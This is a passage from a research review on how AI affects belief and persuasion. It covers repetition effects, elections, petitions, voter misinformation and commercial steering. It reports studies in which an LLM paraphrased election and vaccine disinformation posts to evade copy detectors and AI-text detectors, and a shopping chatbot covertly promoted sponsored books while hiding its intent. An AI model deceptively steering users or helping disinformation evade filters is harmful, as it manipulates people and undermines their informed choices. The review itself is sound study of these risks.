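In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues helped some users notice errors by highlighting in red any number to which the model had assigned a low probability. Accuracy on the difficult choice rose from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when they also highlighted high-probability numbers in green. Many people who saw red asked a second question, but they seldom did so when the answer was already right. This suggests that users in the first experiment accepted wrong answers partly because they had no sign of which ones to check.

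Li and Aral tested similar colouring on their search answers, and it lowered trust by 0.16 points out of 7, even though some of the text was marked as high-confidence. A designer who wanted to maximise trust would therefore leave the colours out, even though they might help people catch mistakes. Whether the colours help depends on how well they match the errors, since a wrong answer given with high confidence would be coloured green. Red was an unusually good sign of an error in Spatharioti and colleagues' study because they had supplied the model with correct figures for everything except the first question about the difficult choice.

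## Does repetition make AI-generated claims feel true?

People tend to judge a repeated statement as truer than a new one, even when no argument comes with it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s, almost always with statements written by people. There is little reason to expect AI-written claims to be exempt, but nobody seems to have tested whether an AI assistant also gains authority by repeating itself.

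### How the experiment works

A typical experiment on the illusory truth effect has two phases. In the first, participants see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. They often rate how interesting each statement is, which gets them to read it without asking whether it is true. In the second phase, which may follow immediately or weeks later, they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers usually vary which statements each participant sees first, so that the old ones aren't more plausible to begin with.

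In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) describe two main explanations for the effect, of which processing fluency is the dominant one. People find a familiar statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In support of this, researchers have reversed the effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood.

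The other explanation, referential theory, is that repetition strengthens links in memory. Reading that Lima is the capital of Chile (it is the capital of Peru) activates the ideas of Lima, capital cities and Chile and strengthens the connections between them. When the reader sees the statement again, it fits better with what they remember. According to the theory, this effect depends on repeating the statement's meaning, because mentioning Lima and Chile in an unrelated way would build different connections.

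Both explanations may be right, and neither depends on who wrote the statement. The same seems to hold for pictures. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found in *Registered report* that people judged repeated images more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated.

### How large is the effect?

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised perceived truth (*g* = 0.37, confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Many papers left out figures needed for the calculation, so the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how the researchers filled the gaps.

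The 0.37 includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, so the published ones tend to show inflated effects. The correction fits a line relating each study's result to the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and uses that line to estimate the result of a study with a standard error of zero.

Multiplying *g* by the standard deviation converts it to points on a rating scale. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* reports a standard deviation of 0.88 for ratings on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". A *g* of 0.37 is then about a third of a point (0.37 × 0.88), enough to move an average rating from 3.5 to 3.8.

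*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) reports a similar result from the raw answers in 59 studies. Repetition raised ratings by 0.08 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Where participants could answer only "true" or "false", the estimates imply that a typical person calls about 51% of new statements true and 66% of repeated ones. These figures are not corrected for small-study effects and cover only studies with publicly available data.

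The effect also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around the average of 0.08. If the effect follows a bell curve, about one person in five believes repeated statements less than new ones. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) found that such differences were stable across five sessions spanning 33 days.

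### When repetition matters more or less

The table shows the average effect under conditions likely to matter for AI-generated content. The last column again assumes a standard deviation of 0.88.

| Condition | *g* | Points on a six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| People only read or heard the statement at first | 0.47 | 0.41 |
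| People judged its truth at first | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| No cue about its truth | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| A cue that it was false | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 0.55 |

These averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of each gap. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the first three contrasts in the table held up, but the contrast between exact and reworded repetition did not. Only 16 results involved rewording. The safest reading is that rewording a claim doesn't weaken the effect. This matters for AI because LLMs can reword a claim endlessly.

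The smaller effect for headlines suggests that trivia studies overstate how much repetition makes AI-written news or political posts feel true. Researchers choose trivia that people can't judge as true or false, whereas many headlines seem plausible or implausible from the start. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious.

When people judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, most of the effect of repetition disappeared. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that this protection held whether people had seen few or many advertisements. However, it seems to fade after about two days. People who ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true are already judging it, so they may be less susceptible for a while than people who skim an AI summary while looking for something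 else.

Cues that a particular statement was false even reversed the effect, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Ye and colleagues describe this reversal as a pattern in existing studies rather than an established effect. The reversal came mostly from corrections and from sources that participants knew to be unreliable. Simple labels such as "disputed" and general warnings that some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is closer to a general warning than to a cue about a particular claim.

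### Many repetitions in daily life

Most experiments repeat a statement once and test people the same day. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel studied repetition in a more everyday setting by texting trivia statements to 435 Americans over 15 days. Participants replied by rating how interesting each statement was. On day 16, they rated how true each statement was, having seen it between 1 and 16 times, including in the final survey.

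Each doubling of the number of views raised truth ratings by about 0.25 points on a six-point scale. (The paper calls this the gain per logarithmic unit, which in its coding is a doubling.) Sixteen views therefore raised ratings by about one point over a single view. True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones on average, so a false statement that people had seen 16 times seemed about as true as a true one they had seen once.

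Doubling also means each extra view adds less, so the second view adds as much as views nine to sixteen together. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes a similar pattern in experiments that gave people up to 27 exposures and tested them a week later. For *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted 607 people headlines about corporate misconduct over 15 days. Repeated headlines seemed truer, but the conduct they described seemed less wrong.

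Fazio and colleagues paid people for each reply, so participants attended to statements they might otherwise have scrolled past. Nobody contradicted those statements in the meantime, whereas a political campaign's opponents would.

### Conspiracy theories

An earlier study found that the effect of repetition was about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories. This could mean that repetition does little for outlandish claims, but it could also be because participants found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to differ. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with false trivia and conspiracy statements matched for plausibility. For example, they paired the claim that the 2007–2008 financial crisis was a secret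 plot by bankers with a false claim about the founder of the American Red Cross.

Participants rated how interesting 36 statements were, then immediately rated the truth of those 36 and 36 new ones. Among 296 Americans, repetition raised truth ratings from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale for conspiracy statements and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia.

This is good evidence that repetition increases belief in conspiracy theories, but weaker evidence that it increases belief in trivia by the same amount. Belief in trivia rose nearly twice as much. The difference was not quite statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.061), but it was in a secondary one (*p* = 0.044). Bowes and Fazio conclude that there is no meaningful difference, but their follow-up analysis favoured that conclusion by odds of only 1.7 to 1.

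The gain for conspiracy statements is small, at 1.6 points on a 0–100 scale. By comparison, conversations with GPT-4o added 12 to 14 points among undecided people in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

### AI paraphrases of campaign posts

Political campaigns have long posted the same message from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. Identical posts are easy for platforms to filter out and for readers to recognise as coordinated. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could make the tactic more effective by rewording each post.

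The researchers took real copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns. #StopTheSteal falsely claimed that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, and #Plandemic claimed that an elite was using the coronavirus and a vaccine to gain power. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write ten paraphrases of each post, keeping the meaning and length but changing as many words as possible. One post called the vaccine "substantially more dangerous than the virus", which became "riskier than the virus" in one paraphrase and "more unsafe than the virus" in another. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44% more varied than that of the copies, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%.

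In 2024, 1,200 Americans took part in the experiment. One group saw paraphrased posts, another saw copied ones, and a control group saw other posts. In the two campaign groups, seven of the ten posts on the page repeated the message. Immediately afterwards, participants rated how true they found an exact post, a related claim and the campaign's broader story. They also estimated how many others agreed and said whether they would share a post. They then did the same for the other campaign.

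| Outcome, compared with the control group | Paraphrased posts | Copied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact post (six-point scale) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Perceived agreement with the broader story | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Paraphrased posts made participants think more people agreed with the false story, while copied posts made them less willing to share. Across the whole sample, neither kind clearly increased belief in the exact post, the related claim or the broader story.

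When Dash and colleagues directly compared people who saw paraphrased posts with people who saw copies, the difference in perceived agreement could easily have been chance. The two estimates were close, although only the one for paraphrasing was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that paraphrasing creates a false impression of agreement and copying doesn't. The direct comparisons for belief and sharing were also inconclusive. People recalled the paraphrased message better, though part of that difference may arise because some who saw the copies wrote only that the posts had been copied and pasted.

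After reading paraphrases, Republicans' belief in the exact post rose 0.30 points more than Democrats' did. Republicans already believed these posts far more, at 3.9 out of 6 in the control group compared with 2.0 for Democrats. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the confidence interval for the 0.30-point difference runs from almost zero to 0.60, so the result needs replication.

The weak results for belief don't rule out an effect of repetition. The estimated gain of 0.13 points from paraphrasing is about what the meta-analysis predicts for a headline, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The design may also have hidden some of the effect. In standard experiments, people rate old and new statements side by side, and the contrast makes the old ones feel easier to process. Here, participants rated only one kind at a time.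 Many had also heard these claims for years, and seven repetitions on one page made the intent to persuade obvious. Both groups rated the posts above 5 out of 6 for trying to persuade them.

The clearest advantage of AI paraphrasing may be that it evades filters, since software that looks for near-identical posts could miss reworded ones. Dash and colleagues also tried five AI-text detectors on the #StopTheSteal posts. The detectors averaged between 51% and 64% correct, when guessing would give 50%. A campaign that avoids removal can reach more people even if each post is no more convincing.

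### The impression that others agree

Perceived agreement matters because people treat it as evidence. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports experiments with 6,273 Americans in which exposure to false claims increased people's own belief in the claims and their belief that others accepted them by the same amount. A misinformation campaign may therefore mislead people about public opinion as well as the facts.

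Varying the wording and apparent source of a claim doesn't always make repetition more effective. Pillai and Fazio showed 718 people real news headlines, such as several outlets' versions of a story about cocaine hidden in banana shipments. Participants saw some headlines repeated word for word and others reworded, from either one social media user or several. Repetition increased belief by a similar amount in every case.

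With more repetitions, it can matter whether a claim comes from one source or several. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people ten mock social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. Some participants saw the same expert cited in every post, while others saw a different expert cited in each. Confidence rose in both groups after the first few posts. It then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise for those who saw new ones. A second experiment with posts opposing the crops gave the same pattern.

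The two sets of results are compatible. Pillai and Fazio's participants saw each headline three times, scattered among unrelated ones, and would have had to remember who had posted it. Connor Desai and colleagues showed participants up to ten posts on a single debate, where a recurring name is easy to notice. Confidence levelled off even though the posts citing the same expert were reworded each time. An AI campaign would therefore probably gain more from inventing many apparently independent experts than from rewording one expert's claim.

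### Simulated people

Some researchers study misinformation by having LLMs play social media users, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether such simulations reproduce the illusory truth effect. They showed each of four small models five news feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. Each model then rated that post and three new ones.

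Repetition affected the four models differently. Google's Gemma rated repeated claims as truer, as people do. Alibaba's Qwen rated them higher on everything, including how interesting and important they were. Repetition had no effect on the truth ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Meta's Llama rated repeated claims as slightly truer but lower in other respects. Results also depended heavily on the claim and on the other posts in the feed.

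A researcher who had tried only Gemma might have concluded that the simulation worked. But a matching result would not show that the model reached it the way people do. An LLM has the earlier posts in its input when it gives its rating, whereas a person has only a fading memory and a sense of familiarity. The model may also have learned from its training text how people respond to repetition. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings from four models, and collecting more would make the estimates for those models more precise without revealing anything about people.

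### When the same chatbot repeats a claim

No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot repeat the same claims to the same people over days or weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed chatbot users over time, but it tested whether the conversations taught them to detect misinformation on their own.

The closest evidence is about human sources. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, by Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, reports four experiments that paired new and repeated statements with different people. Repetition made both the statement and the person behind it seem more credible, and in the second experiment new statements from that person also seemed more credible. The effect did not appear in the third experiment when participants hadn't first rated the statements' truth. In the fourth and largest,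 with 435 people, it appeared whether or not they had.

The idea that repetition makes AI authoritative combines two separate findings. One is that repetition makes statements, and sometimes the people who make them, more credible. The other is that people often accept an AI's wrong answers. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, they did so from the first conversation, before the AI had repeated anything. If people already trust an assistant, it may have less credibility to gain than a stranger. It also makes many claims on unrelated subjects, so repeating a few may barely affect its reputation.

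Believing what an assistant repeats might be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that trusting repeated claims improves accuracy when a source is usually, but not always, right. In an experiment with 4,947 people, repetition increased belief much less when most of the statements were false, and most participants in that condition showed no effect. Ye and colleagues found no such pattern across earlier studies, perhaps because participants often couldn't tell how many of the statements were true.

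The argument works best when a source's mistakes are occasional slips that it is unlikely to repeat. An LLM that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time. Asking it again would then make the claim more familiar without providing any more evidence that it is true.

Researchers could adapt the text-message experiment to test directly whether repetition gives an AI itself more authority. One assistant would work certain claims into its answers up to 16 times over two weeks, while another made the same number of claims without repeating any. Participants would then rate a mixed list of old and new claims, followed by some new answers from their assistant. Higher ratings for the old claims would be an ordinary illusory truth effect. The experiment would provide evidence of greater authority only if participants also rated the repetitive assistant's new answers more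 highly than the other assistant's.

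## How much do these effects matter outside experiments?

Most participants in persuasion experiments are paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside a study, an AI's argument has to reach people who have other things to do and hold their attention long enough to convince them. Their change of opinion then has to last until it matters, and they have to act on it. Experiments usually measure only the change of opinion, and they nearly guarantee that participants see the argument and stay with it. A covert experiment on Reddit is one of the few exceptions.

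### A worked example

The average shift across a population is the share of people who have the conversation multiplied by the average effect on those people. Suppose 2% of a population talk to an AI as persuasive as the ones that competed against debaters and canvassers, which shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation and by 1.9 points in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. The population's average opinion would move by 0.26 points at once and by 0.04 points months later.

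The 2% is an invented figure, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share who have the conversation | Shift at once | Shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 pp | 0.002 pp |
| 2% | 0.26 pp | 0.04 pp |
| 8% | 1.03 pp | 0.15 pp |
| 24% | 3.10 pp | 0.46 pp |

The last two rows use real US figures. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 24% use chatbots every day, whatever the purpose. Hardly any of these people were talking to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds. The shifts in those rows would occur only if all of them had a persuasive conversation about the same issue and every chatbot argued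 for the same side.

The calculation also assumes that the people who have the conversation are typical. Those who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot probably support the campaign already, so the conversation can't increase their support as much.

An average shift on an attitude scale doesn't measure how many people change sides or change their vote. A 13-point shift takes one person from 20 to 33, still clearly opposed, and another from 45 to 58, past the midpoint into support. The number of people who change sides therefore depends on how many start near the middle, and it can be larger than the average shift suggests. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved the average rating by about 14 points but raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points. However, someone who changes sides on one policy may still vote for the same party as before.

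### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the top two candidates during the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election campaign. They then measured changes in people's opinions of the candidates and voting intentions.

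AI chatbots moved voters much less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the American experiment, which involved more than 2,300 people two months before the election. The AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 percentage points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already had firm views of both candidates, but the countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm this.

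If 2% of the population were Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the American result would imply a shift of 0.08 points towards Harris across the population. If the 2% were instead split evenly between Trump and Harris voters, and each group talked to the other side's AI, the effects would partly cancel. The average shift among the 2% would be 1.2 points towards Harris ((3.9 − 1.5) / 2), or 0.02 points across the population.

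One conversation with the pro-Harris AI had roughly four times the effect of one traditional advertisement tested during the 2016 or 2020 election. But a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked to see it, and the advertisement has the larger total effect once it reaches more than about four times as many people as the AI does.

Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. This is close to the 36% that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o about British policies.

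The AIs' claims were mostly accurate on average, but AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An automated fact-checker rated the claims, and politically balanced groups of laypeople also found the difference. Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, links this to repeated findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones.

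In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai point out that the researchers had told the AIs to be truthful, and suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". Two campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to be truthful and still spread falsehoods at different rates.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it harder to predict what would happen in a real campaign. The warning may have made them more resistant. But they had also agreed to take part, while a voter at home can close the window after the first message.

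### From opinions to actions

A change in how someone intends to vote affects an election only if they vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both opinions and actions in two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

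The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, they also increased donations to the organisation by an average of 8 pence. Participants clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money for it, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

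Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and prompt type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

This evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because each correlation uses only 15 or 8 data points. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to explain. And the correlations compare prompts and models rather than people, so a person's change of mind may still affect what that person does.

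The randomised prompts give better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different strategies. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Researchers who rank strategies only by their effects on opinion may therefore worry about the wrong ones.

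One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act "mobilisation". A campaign chatbot that attracts only supporters may therefore change few minds but still get more people to donate or volunteer.

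Actions also remain after the persuasion fades. A petition signed today still counts next month, even if the signer has lost enthusiasm. People have to wait until polling day to vote, so a conversation that week should matter much more than one months earlier. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to get people to engage for this long outside a paid survey. Voting takes more effort than giving an email address, and their experiments don't show whether AI could raise turnout.

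### Do the effects fade or build up?

The persuasive effects of AI seem to last about as long as those of other political messages. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with articles and video clips from partisan American news channels. In the first, people read an article for or against legalising marijuana, or one about grocery shopping, and answered questions about marijuana policy again in later weeks. Across the experiments, the effect of one short article or clip could last up to a week. In earlier research they review, the effects of some articles halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month, while the effects of campaign ads faded quickly.

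Much less is known about whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day for a year might be influenced far more than a participant in one experiment. Baum and colleagues wanted to measure accumulation but concluded that a reliable experiment would need an unrealistic number of people. In the few earlier studies, a second exposure added less than the first or nothing, and opposing messages could cancel each other out. These results don't rule out accumulation, because it is hard to detect.

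As a rough calculation, suppose someone has a conversation every month that adds 8.8 points, as those with GPT-4o did, and 36% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. The effect right after each conversation would eventually level off at about 14 points (8.8 / (1 − 0.36)). If the conversations were weekly and the effect faded at the same rate, it would level off at around 40 points.

The weekly figure is hard to believe, because people who have already heard an argument learn less from hearing it again. But the gap between 14 and 40 points shows that the answer depends on the effect of each further conversation, which no published experiment on AI persuasion seems to have measured over months.

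### Do the fears outstrip reality?

Sceptics argue that attention, rather than persuasive skill, limits AI's effect on public opinion. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) made an early version of this case, pointing out that free misinformation was already plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of it. Producing more misinformation doesn't make other people want it or give them more time to read it.

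Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that audience size varies more than persuasiveness does. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Tappin also co-wrote several of the experiments that found large AI effects, and his argument applies to them. AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, but a modest difference in audience size would outweigh that advantage.

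In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues conclude that fears about AI's effects on information and persuasion are "likely to outstrip reality". They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and large, lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce. They still see harms, and expect AI's greatest political effects to come from making it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and from governments that build their preferred narratives into AI systems they control.

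These arguments work best for content that has to compete for attention, such as posts and advertisements. People seek out chatbots, however. About half of American adults use one, so the companies that run the most popular assistants already have an audience that a campaign would have to pay for. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots, and they mostly set aside the possibility that mistakes in chatbots' answers would mislead ordinary users.

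However, chatbots can have a large audience without having a large political one. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean analysis of the October survey, reports that 40% of the people using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. Since 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information, that is about 3% of all American adults (0.08 × 0.40). A larger share of these users, 71%, wanted to check whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate.

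Political use of chatbots may grow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that researchers and AI companies already envision campaigns having their own chatbots for voters to question. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of registered voters polled in May planned to get political information from chatbots. The October survey found a lower figure, but it covered all adults and asked about current use rather than plans, so the difference doesn't show that interest fell.

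A slant in one widely used assistant could also push all its users the same way, whereas the effects of rival campaigns can cancel out. University of Amsterdam (2025) describes the Dutch data protection authority's test of chatbots as voting aids. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Several other parties were rarely recommended, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. The test doesn't show how many real voters followed such advice, but anyone who did was likely to be sent towards the same few parties.

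Small effects can also decide close elections. Suppose 2% of a million voters talk to a persuasive AI and 5% of those 20,000 switch from one leading candidate to the other. Those 1,000 switches would change the gap between the candidates by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the conversations happened months before the election and only 15% of the switches lasted, the gap would change by 300 votes, which would rarely matter except in a very close race. Both estimates assume that the other side has no persuasive AI.

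The sceptics therefore have the better case when they doubt that a campaign could use chatbots to transform national opinion. Their case is weaker for the advice people get from assistants they already use, because getting people's attention is less of an obstacle and the advice can influence them even if nobody is trying to persuade them.

### Wrong answers before the midterms

An assistant can also affect an election by giving voters wrong practical information. On October 24, shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the *Washington Post* published a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Wilkins (2026) reported that the review found "a nearly 48-percent error rate" in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

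The 48% is how often the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address, as Wilkins explains further down, not the share of guides that contained errors. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all attempts produced a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22) and 41% produced the right one. Failing to find a district is unhelpful, but less likely to mislead a voter than naming the wrong one. Some of the guides also contained more serious mistakes. For instance, ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate seat that was not up for election.

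Other tests found very different error rates. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) covered one of them for NPR, a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Error rates varied widely by chatbot. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

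At the other extreme, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, collected in January and February. In a test of 497 answers the previous autumn, 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. Part of the improvement may come from a change in format. During the later test, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links, which leave almost no room for factual errors. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists.

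States United also counted an answer as accurate if everything in it was true, even if it left out something important. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Someone relying on one of these lists could believe that an omitted candidate was not running, even though every name on the list was correct.

The tests used different questions, in different states and months, so they don't give a single error rate for chatbots. They are more useful for identifying risky questions. Chatbots seem to do worst when the answer depends on an exact address or a changing list of candidates.

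Combining error rates with exposure gives a rough idea of how many people are affected. According to Lee, 40% of people using chatbots for election information, or about 3.2% of American adults, asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each of them received one answer and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about one adult in 530 would have received a potentially misleading answer. The risk would be higher for people who asked several questions, and those who checked the answer elsewhere might come to no harm.

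This estimate leaves out people who never opened a chatbot. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that about 60% of Americans read AI summaries of search results, so the accuracy of those summaries may matter more than that of chatbots. The earlier estimate also doesn't show whether AI left voters worse informed overall, since they might otherwise have found wrong information elsewhere. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, Huo found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time and compared well with search engines.

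### Steering shoppers

Shopping lacks several of the obstacles that limit political persuasion. A shopper chooses to use the assistant, wants a recommendation and can buy immediately, before any effect fades. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

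| How people chose their book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

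People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search engine, but those two conditions differ in both format and promotion. The neutral chatbot is a better baseline. Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points compared with that baseline, while putting sponsored books first in a chat made no clear difference.

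Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and 15% did when it was hiding its intent. The chatbot also sold fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent. A company that wanted to steer customers without their noticing would therefore get a smaller effect, though one still well above that of ordinary search placement.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much the steering harmed anyone. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and they kept it about as often after persuasion as after an ordinary search. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. A shop that promoted overpriced or inferior products could do much more damage. But the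 books were free, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. If an assistant had steered each of them once, as strongly as in the experiment, about 8% of all consumers would have bought a sponsored product because the assistant persuaded them (0.23 × 34.4). The true figure is probably far lower, because many assistants may not promote products this way. Companies rarely publish the instructions that would show which ones do.

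## Is generative AI eroding trust in accurate information?

"Erosion of trust" can mean three things. People may trust news organisations and other institutions less than they used to. They may doubt a true report or a genuine video because AI could have made it. Or they may move their trust from journalists and experts to AI systems.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Repeated surveys can show that trust in news is falling, but attributing the decline to AI also requires comparing people who differ in little besides their exposure to AI. Showing that AI makes people doubt true content requires an experiment with both true and false items, because more doubt about only the false ones would be an improvement. To show that trust is moving from news to AI, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and check whether their trust in AI rises as their trust in news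 falls.

### Trust in the news

Trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began asking about it in 2015, according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories. The share who say they trust news most of the time fell from 40% to 37%. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 places, and by at least 5 percentage points in 19. In the United States it fell 5 points to 25%, and only 15% of right-leaning Americans trust the news. The share of people concerned about fake news online rose 4 points to 62%.

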